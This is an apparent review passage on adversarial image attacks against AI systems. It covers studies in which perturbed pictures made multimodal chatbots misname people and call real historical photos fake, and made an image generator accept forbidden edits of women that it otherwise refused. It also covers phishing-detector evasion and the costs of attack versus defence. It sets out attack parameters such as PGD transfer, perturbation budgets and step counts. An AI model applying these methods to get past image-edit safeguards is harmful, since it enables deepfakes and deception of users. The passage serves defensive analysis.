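In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered pictures so that AI models perceived something different from what a person would see. They tested six chatbots that accept pictures (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Llama 4 Maverick) and several image generators. The models answered honestly about the wrong subject, so training them to refuse harmful requests would not have helped.

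| Test | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Eight photographs of historical events, six models | The model called the event fake | 37.5–100% |
| 90 altered photographs of famous people, four models | The model gave the chosen wrong name | 22–54% |
| The same photographs | The model failed to name the right person | 84–96% |
| 100 altered photographs of public figures, one image generator | The generator accepted an edit it normally refused | 86% |

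The transfer attack used ordinary PGD and public CLIP models, and the basic technique was about ten years old. Zhang and colleagues ran 15,000 steps per picture, with most of the benefit coming in the first 10,000. They did not report how much this cost.

The usual perturbation budget was 8/255. At 4/255, almost no attacks produced the chosen name. Pictures with prominent text were harder to alter convincingly, and medicine packets needed a budget of 32/255. Zhang and colleagues chose suitable pictures by hand for many of the tests. Some users might notice the changes, or become suspicious if a chatbot mentioned an object that wasn't there. But an attacker can make up for a low success rate by testing several versions privately and publishing only one that works.

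Small changes help an attacker here because a user who sees an ordinary picture has no reason to doubt the chatbot's description. They can also help after a defender blocks a simpler attack. Zhang and colleagues write that in late 2025 users prompted Grok to produce millions of sexual deepfakes, mostly of women. X, which hosts Grok, then tightened its rules for editing pictures of women. In a test of one type of forbidden edit, Grok's image generator refused every unaltered picture of a woman but accepted 81% of the altered ones.

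### The costs of attack and defence

Attacks may take less work to demonstrate than defences take to build, which *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Youqian Zhang, 2026) gives as one reason why defences lag behind. Researchers can demonstrate an attack by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions. A defence has to work across many models and against attackers who adapt, without making the product much worse. Engineers then have to build it into a real system.

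As evidence that research on defences lags behind research on attacks, Youqian Zhang counted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. The totals depend heavily on the choice of reviews. One review of black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and five defence papers, while one on certified robustness cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Still, 11 of the 16 reviews cite more papers on attacks than on defences. The count doesn't measure the resources that either kind of work requires.

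The chatbot study fits the argument well, since an old and simple attack still works and no known defence is both practical and broadly effective. The phishing detectors fit it less well, because one of them was improved without a new algorithm. Ji and colleagues added 103 logos to a reference list of 3,064, which raised Phishpedia's detection rate on pages imitating brands on the list from 74.46% to 87.97%, or about 42,000 more pages out of 312,355. Somebody has to keep the list up to date, and a longer list slows the detector.

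This supports an objection Youqian Zhang considers, that the main difficulty may be putting existing defences into practice. Much of the burden of ID.me's defence came from running it, which required staff for the video calls and delayed honest claimants.

An attack that is cheap to demonstrate can still be expensive to use for crime. Apruzzese and colleagues quote a comment that computing an adversarial example isn't the expensive part of cybercrime. Criminals also need a tool that produces many different attacks without an obvious common pattern. A defender who blocks repeated patterns can therefore raise criminals' costs without making the model more robust.

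### Attacks that nobody sees

Apruzzese and colleagues found no incident caused by adversarial examples or gradient calculations in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. This is limited evidence that attackers don't use these methods, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't prove it.

The phishing detector's queue of uncertain pages is especially likely to miss effective attacks. The system that Draganovic and colleagues describe blocks pages with a high phishing score, sends those with a middling score to analysts and lets those with a low score through as harmless. If another detector works the same way, a page that an attacker has optimised well enough will get a low score, and no analyst will look at it. The queue would then contain mainly attacks that only partly worked.

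Ji and colleagues' sample avoids some of this bias because it started from phishing addresses reported to an industry group, whether or not the tested detectors had caught them. But somebody still had to recognise and report each page. Firms also have reasons to keep successful attacks secret and, as Youqian Zhang notes, their own defences. The few published cases show that simple tricks work, but we can't use them to estimate what share of attackers use anything more advanced.

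### Checks around the model

In the ID.me and phishing cases, a defender could gain more from checks around the model than from making the model resistant to small perturbations. Checking a driving licence against official records would force a fraudster to obtain a real person's details or a genuine document, even if the wig fooled the face check. Comparing each new face with those on existing accounts would make it harder to use one face for several accounts. Neither of these channel-level defences depends on how the attacker altered the picture.

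*SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) reports tests in which realistic changes requiring few resources reduced phishing detectors' performance by 3% to 10%. Some detectors withstood the most realistic attacks, so the choice of detector matters too.

Human review helps only if the right cases reach a person in time. The detector that Draganovic and colleagues describe let users open uncertain pages, so its analysts could protect later visitors and improve the model but couldn't protect the first victims. Reviewing 9,000 pages a month at two minutes each would take 300 hours, or about two full-time analysts. Blocking every uncertain page until an analyst had reviewed it would protect more people but also shut them out of harmless sites.

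Draganovic and colleagues suggest prioritising pages that fool both the detector and people. If two pages each get 100 visitors, and one deceives 5% of them and the other 90%, blocking the second protects 90 people instead of five. For pictures sent to a chatbot, the same priority favours defending against small perturbations, because a human reviewer is most likely to pass an altered picture that looks normal.
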